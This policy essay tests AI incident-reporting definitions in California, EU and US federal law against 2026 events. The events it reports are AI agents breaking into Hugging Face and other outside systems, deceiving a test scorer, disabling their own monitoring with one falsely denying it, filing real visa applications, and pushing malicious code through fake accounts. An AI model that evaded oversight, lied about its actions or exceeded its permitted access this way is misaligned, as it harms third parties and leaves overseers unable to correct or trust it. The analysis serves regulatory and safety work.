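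A lawyer for the company would reply that the wording ties the increased risk to the manner of the *deception*. The hacking and coordination alarmed people, but the deception consisted mostly of crude trial attempts to deceive a scorer, which by themselves are little evidence of catastrophic risk. This reply depends on separating the deception from the rest of the episode, but the agents did much of the hacking to learn how to deceive the scorer. According to Greenblatt, that was the most common reason they gave for joining the attack.

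The breach probably still falls short of the definition, because "demonstrates" is a strong word and nobody has shown how these events could lead to 50 casualties or a billion dollars in losses. But it comes closer to meeting the definition than Snow's remark suggests. Snow spoke sixteen days before OpenAI and the investigators published their reports, when the answer was fairly clear from what was public. The investigators examined almost nothing outside the week of 7 to 13 July. Agents had been leaving each other messages during training since May, and they continued to attack OpenAI's own network until 19 July, so the records from those weeks could change the answer.

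### The replies from Wiener and the governor's office

In July, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considered the law strong, that he had worked hard with Governor Newsom to produce a bill "that he would sign", and that the work was not finished. By September, he was arguing that Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier AI safety bill, instead. That bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Wiener told Mission Local that it would have covered the breach because there were several ways to trigger it.

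Tara Gallegos, a spokesperson for Newsom, replied that this line of questioning ignored SB 53, which Wiener also wrote. She said SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

Gallegos is right that Wiener wrote the law that did not cover the breach, and Wiener, who was running for Congress at the time, had reasons to blame the veto. But the point about updating is weak, because SB 53's yearly review does not extend to the definition that mattered here, that of a critical safety incident. Changing that definition takes a new bill.

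OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it called on California to require monitoring for serious incidents, such as break-ins to computer systems, while models are still in training or under evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*).

Officials heard about the incidents despite the lack of a state duty to report them. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, and GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from an AI governance think tank, notes that the company notified the EU. California's attorney general later subpoenaed OpenAI for information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026). A subpoena can obtain far more information than SB 53's short form would have, but the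 attorney general had to know about the incidents before issuing one.

### The visa applications

In response to the breach, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test logs. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the August hearing that the company had found three cases of its models getting into the systems of real organisations. A misunderstanding with an outside vendor had left the test environment connected to the internet, and the organisations' names closely resembled those of the fictional targets in the test. The models treated the real systems as part of the exercise. SB 53 did not require Anthropic to report any of these cases, because no one was injured and there was apparently no deception. Guru also said that one of the models was not a frontier model, so the reporting duty would not have applied to it even if someone had been hurt.

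The twenty visa applications that Anthropic disclosed in October are the same kind of incident, because a model meant to fill out a practice form used the State Department's real one. Hoefer notes that all twenty were incomplete. Anthropic disclosed them along with other unintended actions, including a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

None of the four clauses covers the applications. The applications did not involve model weights. Filling in a form on a public website is not a cyberattack, and the only crimes the statute lists are murder, assault, extortion and theft. A false application might mislead an official, but the model took nothing from anyone. It is debatable whether Anthropic lost control of the model, because the model crossed a boundary Anthropic had intended, but there is no sign that it resisted being stopped. The answer doesn't affect whether the incident must be reported,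 because the applications injured nobody.

The deception clause covers only deception "against the frontier developer", and if the visa applications deceived anyone, it was the State Department. The case would be less clear if the model had told Anthropic that it had used the practice form, because it would then have misled its developer about where it had been working. Even then, a misdirected visa form would be poor evidence that a catastrophe had become more likely.

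The case matters because, over several months, the model met an obstacle in a practice environment and carried on in the real world. With a visa form, the result is some clutter in a government database, but the same behavior with a chemical plant's control software could be a disaster. Under the state's definition, the two cases would differ only after somebody was hurt. The federal guidance counts a control incident whether or not it affects anyone outside the company, and Hoefer thinks the visa applications look a lot like one.

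### The agents that weakened their own monitoring

On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied having done so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026). OpenAI suggested that the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, or roughly, pushing too hard to complete a task, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

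Of the publicly known 2026 events discussed here, the false denial fits the deception clause best. The agent was working for its own developer, interfered with that developer's monitoring, and gave a false account of what it had done. The instructions were routine, which suggests this was ordinary work rather than a test designed to provoke deception. If the agents ran on a frontier model, three points remain arguable.

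The first question is whether the denial was deception at all. AI models make false statements about their own actions for ordinary reasons, such as losing track of earlier steps in a long task or producing a plausible answer without checking the record. An agent that believed it had permission would also have had no obvious motive to lie. But if the agent's reasoning at the time showed that it knew what it had done, the denial could not credibly be called a mistake. Only OpenAI can check that reasoning, and the legislature did not specify how much a model must know or intend before a false statement counts as a deceptive technique.

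The order of events also matters, because the law requires that the deception be used "to subvert" the controls or monitoring. The agent weakened the monitoring first, apparently without deception, and made the false statement afterwards. OpenAI could argue that the lie only covered up a past act and did not help to subvert anything. That argument fails if the monitoring was still weak when the agent denied touching it, because the denial would have helped to keep it weak. Even if engineers had already repaired the monitoring, the false answer could lead them to blame the wrong cause and leave the same gap open for the next agent. The purpose of the clause favours treating the denial as part of the subversion, but its wording supports that reading less clearly.

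The other agent weakened the monitoring but, as far as is known, did not lie about it. The clause does not apply without deception, even if both agents did the same damage to OpenAI's ability to see what its models were doing.

As in the Hugging Face case, the hardest condition is whether the incident materially increased catastrophic risk. The case for reporting is that monitoring is supposed to catch all other failures, so an agent that weakens it and conceals the fact makes every one of them harder to stop. After the July breach, OpenAI concluded that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face, had it been running. It then made such monitoring compulsory for much of its research.

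OpenAI's best answer, that this was "benign" over-persistence, deserves to be taken seriously. An agent that removes an obstacle to finish a task is not plotting to escape, and if it only misread its permissions, better instructions might fix the problem. But a harmless motive is little reassurance about the consequences. OpenAI blamed the July breach on four patterns of misbehaviour: persistence, cheating, unauthorised communication and agents adopting each other's goals. In that breach, the agents broke into another company just to pass a test.

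OpenAI's admission that it could not explain the behaviour makes the incident less likely to be reportable under SB 53, although an engineer would find an unexplained failure of monitoring more worrying than an explained one. The episode has to demonstrate an increase in risk, and a company that does not understand what happened can truthfully say that nothing has been demonstrated. Arnold and Llerena had objected to this requirement in July, arguing that reports are supposed to produce the information needed to judge the risk, so it makes little sense to require the judgement before the report.

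A regulator who demanded a report about the agent that lied would have a reasonable argument, but a court might still side with the company on the meaning of "demonstrates". OpenAI would have been prudent to file a report, since the form requires little information. It may have done so, but SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law, so outsiders could not use a records request to get a copy.

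### The words that decided the results

The Hugging Face breach fell outside the loss-of-control clause because of the word "injury", and probably outside the deception clause because of "materially increased" and "demonstrates". The exception for evaluations, though prominent in press coverage, probably made no difference to the outcome. The decisive words for the visa applications were "injury" and "against the frontier developer". The decisive words for the monitoring cases were "deceptive techniques", which excludes one agent, and "materially increased", which leaves it unclear whether the other is covered.

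Legislators added two of these conditions late. When SB 53 became law, Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that industry lobbying had weakened it. The July 2025 text counted loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", which would very likely have covered the breach. It also counted deception of the developer, with no condition about catastrophic risk, so the faked transcripts and the false denial would both have had a good chance of qualifying. The visa applications would not have qualified under that text either.

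The drawback of the older wording is that a developer might have had to report every faked output its engineers found, including feeble ones. Models often try to cheat during tests, and most of these reports would be of little use to an emergency office. A report of an intrusion by 700 agents would have been more useful.

Only the table's overall result for Hugging Face reflects the state's position. The entries for the individual clauses and for the other events are interpretation.

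| Event | Harm | Weights clause | Catastrophic-harm clause | Loss-of-control clause | Deception clause | Whom the developer told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face, July | Private data and credentials taken; no injuries | Not met | Not met: damage far below $1 billion | Not met: no injury | Probably not met: increased catastrophic risk not demonstrated | Hugging Face, law enforcement, EU authorities, the public |
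| Anthropic model files 20 visa applications, May and August | False filings, none processed | Not met | Not met | Not met: no injury | Not met: no known deception of Anthropic | State Department and the public, in October |
| OpenAI agent weakens monitoring, no known denial | Weaker oversight; no reported injury | Not met | Not met | Not met: no injury | Not met: no known deception | The public, in October |
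| OpenAI agent weakens monitoring and falsely denies it | Weaker oversight; no reported injury | Not met | Not met | Not met: no injury | Arguable: depends on "deceptive techniques", "to subvert" and "materially increased" | The public, in October |

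## Wider definitions: EU law, US federal guidance and proposed amendments

The events of 2026 fell outside California's definition mainly because nobody was hurt. A legislature that wants such events reported has to base the duty on something other than injury, such as a model or an intruder getting past a control, a model showing a dangerous capability, or a near miss. Most real schemes combine several types of trigger. California's adds one control trigger, the deception clause, to a harm trigger.

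### Four kinds of trigger

Harm is the easiest trigger to enforce. Deaths and repair bills leave evidence outside the company, so an official can check later whether the company should have reported. A harm trigger can also catch failures that nobody foresaw, unless the drafter restricts the causes, as California did. But the report comes after the damage, and it can be hard to trace harm back to a model, especially a stolen one.

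A control trigger applies when someone or something bypasses a limit on what a model may do, or the means of monitoring and stopping it. It would have covered the Hugging Face breach, the visa applications and the weakened monitoring at OpenAI. It doesn't cover harm from a model that stays within its limits, such as the hypothetical dosing error that kills sixty hospital patients. How much a company must report also depends on how many limits it sets. A careful developer whose agent breaches strict permissions every hour could have more to report than a careless one whose agent has no restrictions to breach.

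Under a capability trigger, a developer reports when tests show that a model can do something dangerous, whether or not it has done it. California's legislators considered one in July 2025 and dropped it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share information with each other about "capabilities of concern", vulnerabilities and threats, though it found the details of how they use the agreement unclear. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in August 2026 OpenAI publicly announced that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a threshold at which it might carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. The company also said it had paused some internal work on the model until it could put stronger security in place.

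Capability reports give the most warning, but a company has nothing to report if it runs no tests or its tests are too weak to detect the capability. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, objected to a proposed framework for governing frontier AI partly because there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control, or even a model's ability to help with cyber, chemical or biological attacks.

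Near misses are hard to define because the drafter has to specify which outcome was narrowly avoided. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, defines an incident as an event that caused or could have caused real-world harm, and calls the second kind a near miss. Under that definition, the visa applications were probably a near miss. The federal guidance defines a near miss as an event that almost became a control incident. Under that definition, the visa applications were a full incident, and a near miss would have been a firewall stopping the model before it reached the State Department's website. A near-miss trigger captures the most events but is also the most burdensome, since almost any event could have ended badly under some assumption.

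### The EU's definition of a serious incident

The EU relies mainly on harm, but it sets the bar far lower than California does. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes the definition in Article 3(49) of the AI Act. A serious incident is a malfunction or other incident involving an AI system that results, "directly or indirectly", in at least one of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
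- serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of obligations under EU law that are intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A single death meets this definition, whether the model helped with a weapon, evaded control or made an arithmetic error. The dosing error would count. The twelve nerve agent deaths, which are hard to place under California's definition, would also count, because "indirectly" allows for a human poisoner between the model and the victims.

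The definition still requires that the event lead to one of these outcomes, so an alarming event that causes none of them falls outside it. DLA Piper notes that many of the terms are vague or undefined and that industry has widely criticised them. The definition does not specify, for instance, how much property damage is "serious".

Article 55 covers incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models, those "with systemic risk", which the EU's 10^25 threshold is meant to identify. Their providers must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. They report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, and where appropriate to national authorities. The phrase "keep track of", which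 California's incident duty lacks, is useful because a company that never looks for incidents will struggle to argue that it complied.

The two articles are mismatched because Article 3(49) concerns an AI *system*, meaning a finished product such as a chatbot, while Article 55 concerns the *model* inside it. The European Commission (2025) drafted guidance on serious incidents, but it covers only "high-risk" systems and expressly excludes incidents involving general-purpose models. Providers of those models therefore rely heavily on the EU's Code of Practice.

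### What the Code of Practice adds

Signing the Code is voluntary, but regulators will presume that a company which follows it complies with the Act, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Other companies have to prove compliance another way.

The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) lists serious cybersecurity breaches among the events to report, even if nobody is injured. These include cyberattacks and the removal of model weights, whether an outsider takes them or the model copies itself out. If spies copied the weights of a signatory's best model, the company would have to tell the AI Office within days, while California would not require a report until someone was hurt.

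The Act's list of outcomes does not include security breaches. The Code may treat a serious breach as a form of serious harm to property, or it may go further than the Act. A company that hasn't signed the Code could dispute that the Act covers breaches.

The chapter does not require a signatory to report a near miss on its own, but a report of a serious incident must include connected patterns from the signatory's monitoring, such as data on near misses.

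### Why OpenAI told the EU about the breach

OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach, which California did not require it to report. The Code probably explains most of the difference. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes OpenAI as a full signatory, and agents breaking into another company's servers is close to the clearest example of a cyberattack by a model. The Act's own list also gives some support for reporting, because the agents took private data. If any of it was personal, the breach may have infringed obligations that protect the EU's fundamental right to data protection.

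Commentators disagree about whether EU law *required* the notice. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model is on the market. Anselm Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the breach likely fell outside the reporting regime, because the evaluation was internal, the model was unreleased, and Article 55 applies to providers of models that are on the market. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, disagree about this breach but warn that future incidents may not be reportable.

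The exemption has an exception for real-world testing. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reported that it is unclear how this exception applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines testing in real-world conditions as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, run outside the laboratory to gather data. OpenAI had not planned a trial on Hugging Face's servers, so the exception may not apply there.

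A better argument for reporting is that the exemption protects testing, and breaking into a stranger's computers is no longer part of the test. The condition about the market is still an obstacle, because OpenAI has called an unreleased internal model chiefly responsible for the breach. But Article 55 applies to *providers* of models with systemic risk, and OpenAI was already one because of the models it had released. The duty to report "serious incidents" is not expressly limited to incidents involving those models. The Code also supports reporting, since its signatories commit to tracking serious incidents across a model's whole lifecycle. On balance, Bastians and Herbosch seem to have the stronger argument, though a court could easily side with Küsters.

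A cautious lawyer would have advised filing anyway, because an unnecessary report costs very little compared with a potential fine. In August, the Commission gained the power to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice.

OpenAI's later conduct doesn't show a clear rule for when to report. According to The Next Web, its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there, using it to pass messages to each other. Nothing was stolen, and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, yet OpenAI filed an incident report. In the same month the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in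 contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which broke that story, says the law is not entirely clear on how serious an incident has to be. Ana Maria Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that by October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' hacking, and that lawyers were still disputing how far the Act reaches.

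The EU definition is wider than California's, but it is not a definition of near misses or lost control. It reached further in some cases in 2026, largely because a voluntary code filled in the details and companies chose not to test the exemption.

### The federal definition of a control incident

US federal agencies based their definition on control rather than harm. In the October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, a control incident occurs when one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise policies, controls or security measures the operator imposed to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. Such an incident can happen during development, evaluation or use.

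The agencies define an action as "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it. A **prompt injection** is text that an attacker plants where an agent will read it, such as a hidden order on a web page to forward the user's emails. If the agent obeys, the agencies treat the action as instructed, and the attack doesn't count as the primary cause of a control incident. They treat a model with a deliberately planted backdoor the same way.

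The distinction helps with diagnosis, because an agent that obeys a planted order and one that breaks rules on its own initiative have different faults and need different remedies. Hoefer makes this point about jailbreaks, which may produce the same headlines as unprompted misbehaviour but involve a user tricking the model into ignoring its safeguards. But the distinction causes two problems as a legal trigger. A hijacked agent endangers the public just as much, so a reporting law modelled on this definition would need another clause for attacks. The company would also have to establish the cause, which could take weeks, before it knew whether the event was reportable.

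In the Hugging Face breach, hundreds of agents joined the attack after using a message board where other agents had posted. The agencies don't say whether an agent that takes orders from another agent has been "instructed". The sensible reading is that these agents were not, because the agents that started the attack had no instruction from anyone, and an incident can involve "one or more" agents. A developer could still argue that an agent that has gone wrong is an adversarial source for the others.

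The monitoring cases at OpenAI are also difficult because the agents took routine instructions as permission. If an engineer told an agent to clear whatever was blocking a job, and a monitoring program was blocking it, the company could say the engineer had instructed the action. The wording "directed to take the action" supports the opposite reading, because nobody specifically directed the agent to weaken the monitoring.

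The limits can be "explicit or implicit". Including implicit limits matters for the visa applications, because the practice form implied that the model should stay off the real State Department website, even if nobody had told it to. If the definition covered only explicit limits, a developer could keep events from counting as incidents by writing vague instructions. People will disagree afterwards about what was implied, but the agencies reduce this problem by also advising developers to give agents instructions that clearly identify the task's scope and limits.

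The largest difference from California's definition is that an event can be a control incident without harming outsiders. The actions "may or may not affect an external party", though any such effect bears on severity. An agent that disables its monitor inside the company's own network has caused an incident even if it does nothing else.

The agencies also distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which the computer system or the information is the target. One event can be both. The Hugging Face breach was a control incident for OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face. Theft of model weights by human hackers is only a cybersecurity incident. An agent that makes payments, contacts outsiders or moves machinery without authorisation may cause a control incident that involves no hacking. Companies that send every suspected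 incident to their cybersecurity team, and ask it only whether an intruder got in, will therefore overlook some control incidents.

"Significant" is the weakest word in the definition, because the agencies leave it undefined and ask each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores. They list severity scoring among the areas for future work. They also advise building security on the expectation that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". If that's right, agents will often get past controls, and the number of reports will depend almost entirely on what each company considers significant. That is tolerable in voluntary guidance, but a statute with the same wording would let each company decide whether it has to report.

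A control *near miss* is an event that did not result in a control incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". The agencies value near misses because they may reveal weak controls. Hoefer adds that a large collection of them could also show which events look alarming in tests but rarely lead to harm, so officials would know what they can safely ignore.

This definition leaves out most malicious use because it excludes adversarial sources, such as a criminal who directs a model. The White House's AI task force is also interested in breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. It has put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for companies to flag incidents to the government.

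### Proposals to widen the duty

In a September 2026 brief for GovAI, Zaheed Kara proposes the broadest set of changes. Kara recommends that mandatory regimes cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. As evidence, Kara cites how the public learned of the recent incidents, which was from independent researchers, companies that agents had breached, government evaluators and developers that chose to disclose. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, but the news did not come through them, which suggests that those laws have gaps.

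The recommendation about training and internal use would do more in Europe than in California, because it would settle the European argument about whether the reporting duty covers unreleased models. California's duty already covers them, but its injury requirement excludes most testing incidents. A California amendment that only added the words "including during training and evaluation" would not have changed whether the Hugging Face breach had to be reported.

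OpenAI's request to California in August 2026 was much narrower. The company asked for monitoring for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development. It defined those incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

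The word "could" extends the definition to attempts and perhaps to behaviour that only shows the ability. The rest of the definition is narrow, and fits the Hugging Face breach almost perfectly but little else. The visa applications bypassed no known security control and exposed no confidential information. The agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring got past the developer's own controls, not a third party's. An agent that broke into a water company and shut down its pumps without reading any files would arguably be excluded too, because both conditions must be met. OpenAI deserves credit for proposing a rule that would have covered its own failure, but a law with this wording would mainly cover repeats of the July 2026 breach.

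California's government has since proposed going much further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published on 18 November, announced recommendations that include expanded incident reporting, independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, and power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It does not specify which further events would become reportable, and the drafting of SB 53 showed that this detail matters more than a general call to expand reporting. In *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, Anna Washenko (2026) reported on 7 December that a bill called the Assure Act would extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to the development of models. The Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and others had also concluded in November that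 California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

While these proposals mostly concern which events to report, Matias and Zhang, of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, want to change which technologies the duty covers. They argue that a threshold based on training computation cannot account for agents, because the danger also depends on how autonomously an agent acts, which tools it has and where people use it. For example, a weaker model with a company's bank password can do more damage than a stronger one that can only chat. By early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools, and half of the downloaded agents were designed to operate in unconstrained environments.

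They also note that the developer of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, often cannot see what happens to it. They want reporting to cover every company that adapts, hosts or deploys a model. They are right about where the information is, since a cloud provider or a bank may see an incident that the developer never hears about.

Wider definitions mean that far more people have to understand and obey the law. The few frontier developers can each employ a team to handle reports, but the thousands of small businesses that use agents cannot. Matias and Zhang suggest infrastructure that reduces the burden of reporting. For now, a small agency's time seems better spent on compulsory reporting by frontier developers and an easy voluntary channel for everyone else. That judgement should change if serious incidents start to come mainly from smaller models.

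### Objections to a wider duty

The most common objection to wider definitions is that they are vague. The Institute for Security and Technology compares "critical safety incident" with the terms of the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, a 2022 federal law. Four years after that law passed, the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. This is a serious reason not to pass a broad duty and leave an agency to define it. But narrow definitions can be vague too, as California's deception clause shows. A control trigger can be more precise, because a company can usually check its logs to see whether a model reached a server it had no permission to use. It is much harder to estimate how much more likely a catastrophe has become. The risk of vagueness is therefore a reason to tie the duty to facts that a company can look up.

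Officials could also be flooded with trivial reports. Near misses are the most likely cause, and requiring a prompt report of every blocked attempt would be a mistake. Events that reach the outside world seem to be far fewer. In November, the Governor of California's office referred to "dozens" of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. An agency can read that many reports, and although the true number is surely higher because some incidents remain undiscovered, it would have to be enormously higher to justify not requiring reports of these events.

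Companies may also object that reports on unreleased models would reveal trade secrets, such as what a new model can do or how they train it. But California already exempts incident reports from its public records law, and an initial report can describe what a model did without explaining how the company built it. The objection is stronger against proposals to share lessons across the industry. A useful account of how an agent escaped may reveal the design of the test environment, and would interest hackers as well as competitors. Officials would need to remove sensitive details before sharing the lesson.

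Burden is a better argument against compulsory monitoring than against reporting, because a short form takes little time, while watching thousands of agents takes computing power and engineers. OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new safeguards. In Quiroz-Gutierrez's article, the technology executive Darren Kimura observes that large companies may absorb such costs more easily than their competitors, and that advantage could be an unstated motive for OpenAI's proposal. This effect on competition is real, but exempting smaller developers from monitoring would let a company train one of the most powerful models in the world and avoid reporting its failures by not looking for them. Regulators could instead scale the monitoring to the number and power of the agents a company runs, so that a firm testing ten agents would not need the same system as a firm testing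 ten thousand.

### A sample trigger

The following clause combines a harm trigger with a control trigger. It leaves out capabilities because the tests for them are not yet reliable enough, and it leaves near misses to a slower reporting channel.

> From the start of training onward, a frontier developer shall report any event in which the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that a frontier model materially contributed to serious harm, or that a model or a person got past a principal safeguard against such harm. The developer need not report that a model or a person got past a safeguard during a test of that safeguard, if the test stayed within its planned limits.

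Most of the words are there to prevent a particular argument.

- **"A frontier developer"** puts the duty on the company most likely to have the logs. Others could report voluntarily.
- **"Shall report any event"** makes the duty compulsory. "Event" is deliberately neutral, so nobody has to decide first whether it was a malfunction, an attack or someone's fault.
- **"From the start of training onward"** covers testing and internal use, and avoids the European dispute about unreleased models.
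- **"Reasonable grounds to believe"** asks what the evidence would suggest to a competent engineer. The company can't wait for certainty, but it doesn't have to report every hunch.
- **"A frontier model"** keeps California's computing threshold, which is crude but easy to check.
- **"Materially contributed to"** covers a model that a criminal directs as well as one acting alone. It excludes a model whose only part was to correct the spelling in the criminal's emails.
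- **"Serious harm"** would mean death or serious injury to five or more people, more than $10 million in property damage, or the loss of an essential service such as water or emergency care for a day. The numbers are a matter of judgement, and an agency should be able to change them without a new act.
- **"A model or a person"** makes it unnecessary to ask who instructed the agent. Thieves, jailbreakers and authors of prompt injections all count.
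- **"Got past"** requires success, but not deception or force. A model that walks through a connection somebody left open has got past the barrier.
- **"A principal safeguard"** needs a closed list: the barrier between a model and outside systems it has no permission to use, the means of monitoring and stopping it, the protection of unreleased weights, and the filters that withhold help with weapons of mass destruction and major cyberattacks. Spending limits and ordinary file permissions are not on it.
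- **"Against such harm"** describes what the safeguard is for. The company does not have to show that this particular event came close to a disaster.
- **"Except in a test of that safeguard"** lets researchers attack their own filters and barriers without filing a report each time they succeed.
- **"That stayed within its planned limits"** ends the exception when the test spills over into someone else's systems.

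The table applies the sample and the existing definitions to real and invented events. All entries except California's position on Hugging Face are interpretations. The EU column covers companies that have signed the Code.

| Event | California | EU | Federal control incident | Sample trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents breach Hugging Face | No | Probably, but disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Model files visa applications on the real website | No | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
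| Agent weakens its developer's monitoring and does not lie about it | No | Probably not | Yes, unless its instructions covered this | Yes |
| Spies copy unreleased weights; nobody is hurt | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dosing error kills sixty patients | Probably not | Yes | No | Yes |
| Firewall stops an agent that tries to leave its test environment | No | No | No, but a near miss | No |

The last row, a single blocked attempt, is deliberately omitted because it shows that the firewall worked and gives an emergency office little to act on. A rise from ten blocked attempts a month to five hundred would be worth knowing about. Developers could report counts every quarter, with a short description of any new method, so that officials could study the trend without treating each attempt as an emergency.

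## Telling an ordinary malfunction from a warning of catastrophic harm

Because the sample clause uses the word "event", a company can report first and work out the cause later. But its staff must still decide how urgently to act, and the official who opens the report must decide whether it describes a routine fault or a warning of catastrophic harm.

In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had an incident that was arguably both an ordinary malfunction and a warning of catastrophic harm. It was running an exercise in which an agent has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, an agent acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's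 GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried permitted methods first, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). When those failed, it concluded that the target network got software from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and picked a project whose maintainer was not involved in the exercise. It submitted a change containing malicious code, then used fake accounts to press for approval. When an outside developer warned about the code, the model called the problem an "honest mistake", appeared to fix it, then tried to put the malicious code back. The maintainer never accepted the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

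### Why the two are hard to separate

An event can be both an ordinary malfunction and a warning. In some of AISI's runs, the instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended solution, an error any test team might make. AISI had also deliberately left the internet connected and turned off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full capabilities. A manager could truthfully classify all of this as faulty test design. But AISI also wrote that it had never before seen risks from autonomy and deception "manifest this clearly, without specific prompting, in the real-world".

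The harm an incident causes is a poor guide to the harm it could have caused. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at about a tenth of full power, the operators found the open valve within half an hour, and the fuel was unharmed. Eighteen months later, a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where the reactor had been running at nearly full power. The operators made much the same mistake, and about half the core melted.

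The cause is also often unknown when the decision is due. When Anthropic disclosed its three break-ins on 30 July, it described them as "closer to operational failures". The models' written reasoning repeatedly referred to the real internet as a simulation, so the company took the attacks for an honest misunderstanding. Anthropic withdrew that description in September, after finding a fourth incident. Closer study had convinced it that the models' reasoning was biased towards the conclusion that let them continue, and that it should not have inferred the models' beliefs from their written reasoning. The correction took about six weeks, while the longest deadline in the state laws is 15 days.

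### Six questions to ask about an event

An investigator can ask six questions about an event, but any of them can mislead if used alone.

The first question is whether anyone instructed the action. If nobody did, the danger may come from the model rather than its user. But many uninstructed actions are harmless, such as renaming a file for neatness, and some of the worst conceivable events would follow instructions, as when a terrorist asks a model for help with a nerve agent and the model complies. Instructions can also be unclear. AISI told its agents to hack but did not tell them to leave third parties alone, because nobody had been sure that models trained to behave well needed that instruction.

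It is easier to check whether a model bypassed a control, because logs usually record it, but this test can miss serious incidents and flag trivial ones. The AISI agents attacked the maintainer without breaking through any barrier, because the institute had given them internet access. An agent that uses an exposed password to read the canteen menu has bypassed a control, but the incident is not worrying.

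The sample clause has the same weakness, because a developer could argue that a connection opened on purpose was never a safeguard. Also requiring developers to report when a model attacked or deceived outsiders without authorisation would close this gap, but it would lead to some trivial reports.

Concealment deserves attention because it misleads the people who would otherwise correct the fault. When somebody publicly challenged the AISI agent's code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. But a coding model that deletes a failing test to make its work look finished is also concealing something, and that is usually just a nuisance. Serious incidents can also occur without concealment. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence in the worst of its own incidents, in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software,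 and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that scan new packages. One of the systems leaked its credentials, which the model used to get into the firm's live database.

A fault that recurs probably has a stable cause. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, so the attack on the maintainer was not an isolated event. But how often a fault recurs does not determine how dangerous it is. A chatbot can miscount the letters in a word a thousand times a day without threatening anyone, whereas a single theft of a model's weights could be catastrophic.

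Another question is whether a stronger model or wider access would make the event worse. This takes account of possible harm as well as harm already done, but the answer is nearly always yes. For example, an agent that misplaces a decimal point in a club's accounts would do far more damage in a central bank's. A stronger model would also reduce some deadly faults, such as the hypothetical dosing error that kills sixty patients, because it would presumably be better at arithmetic. The record of real models is mixed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that this model attacked outsiders more often than two earlier OpenAI models did, but Anthropic's newer models have attacked less often than Mythos 5.

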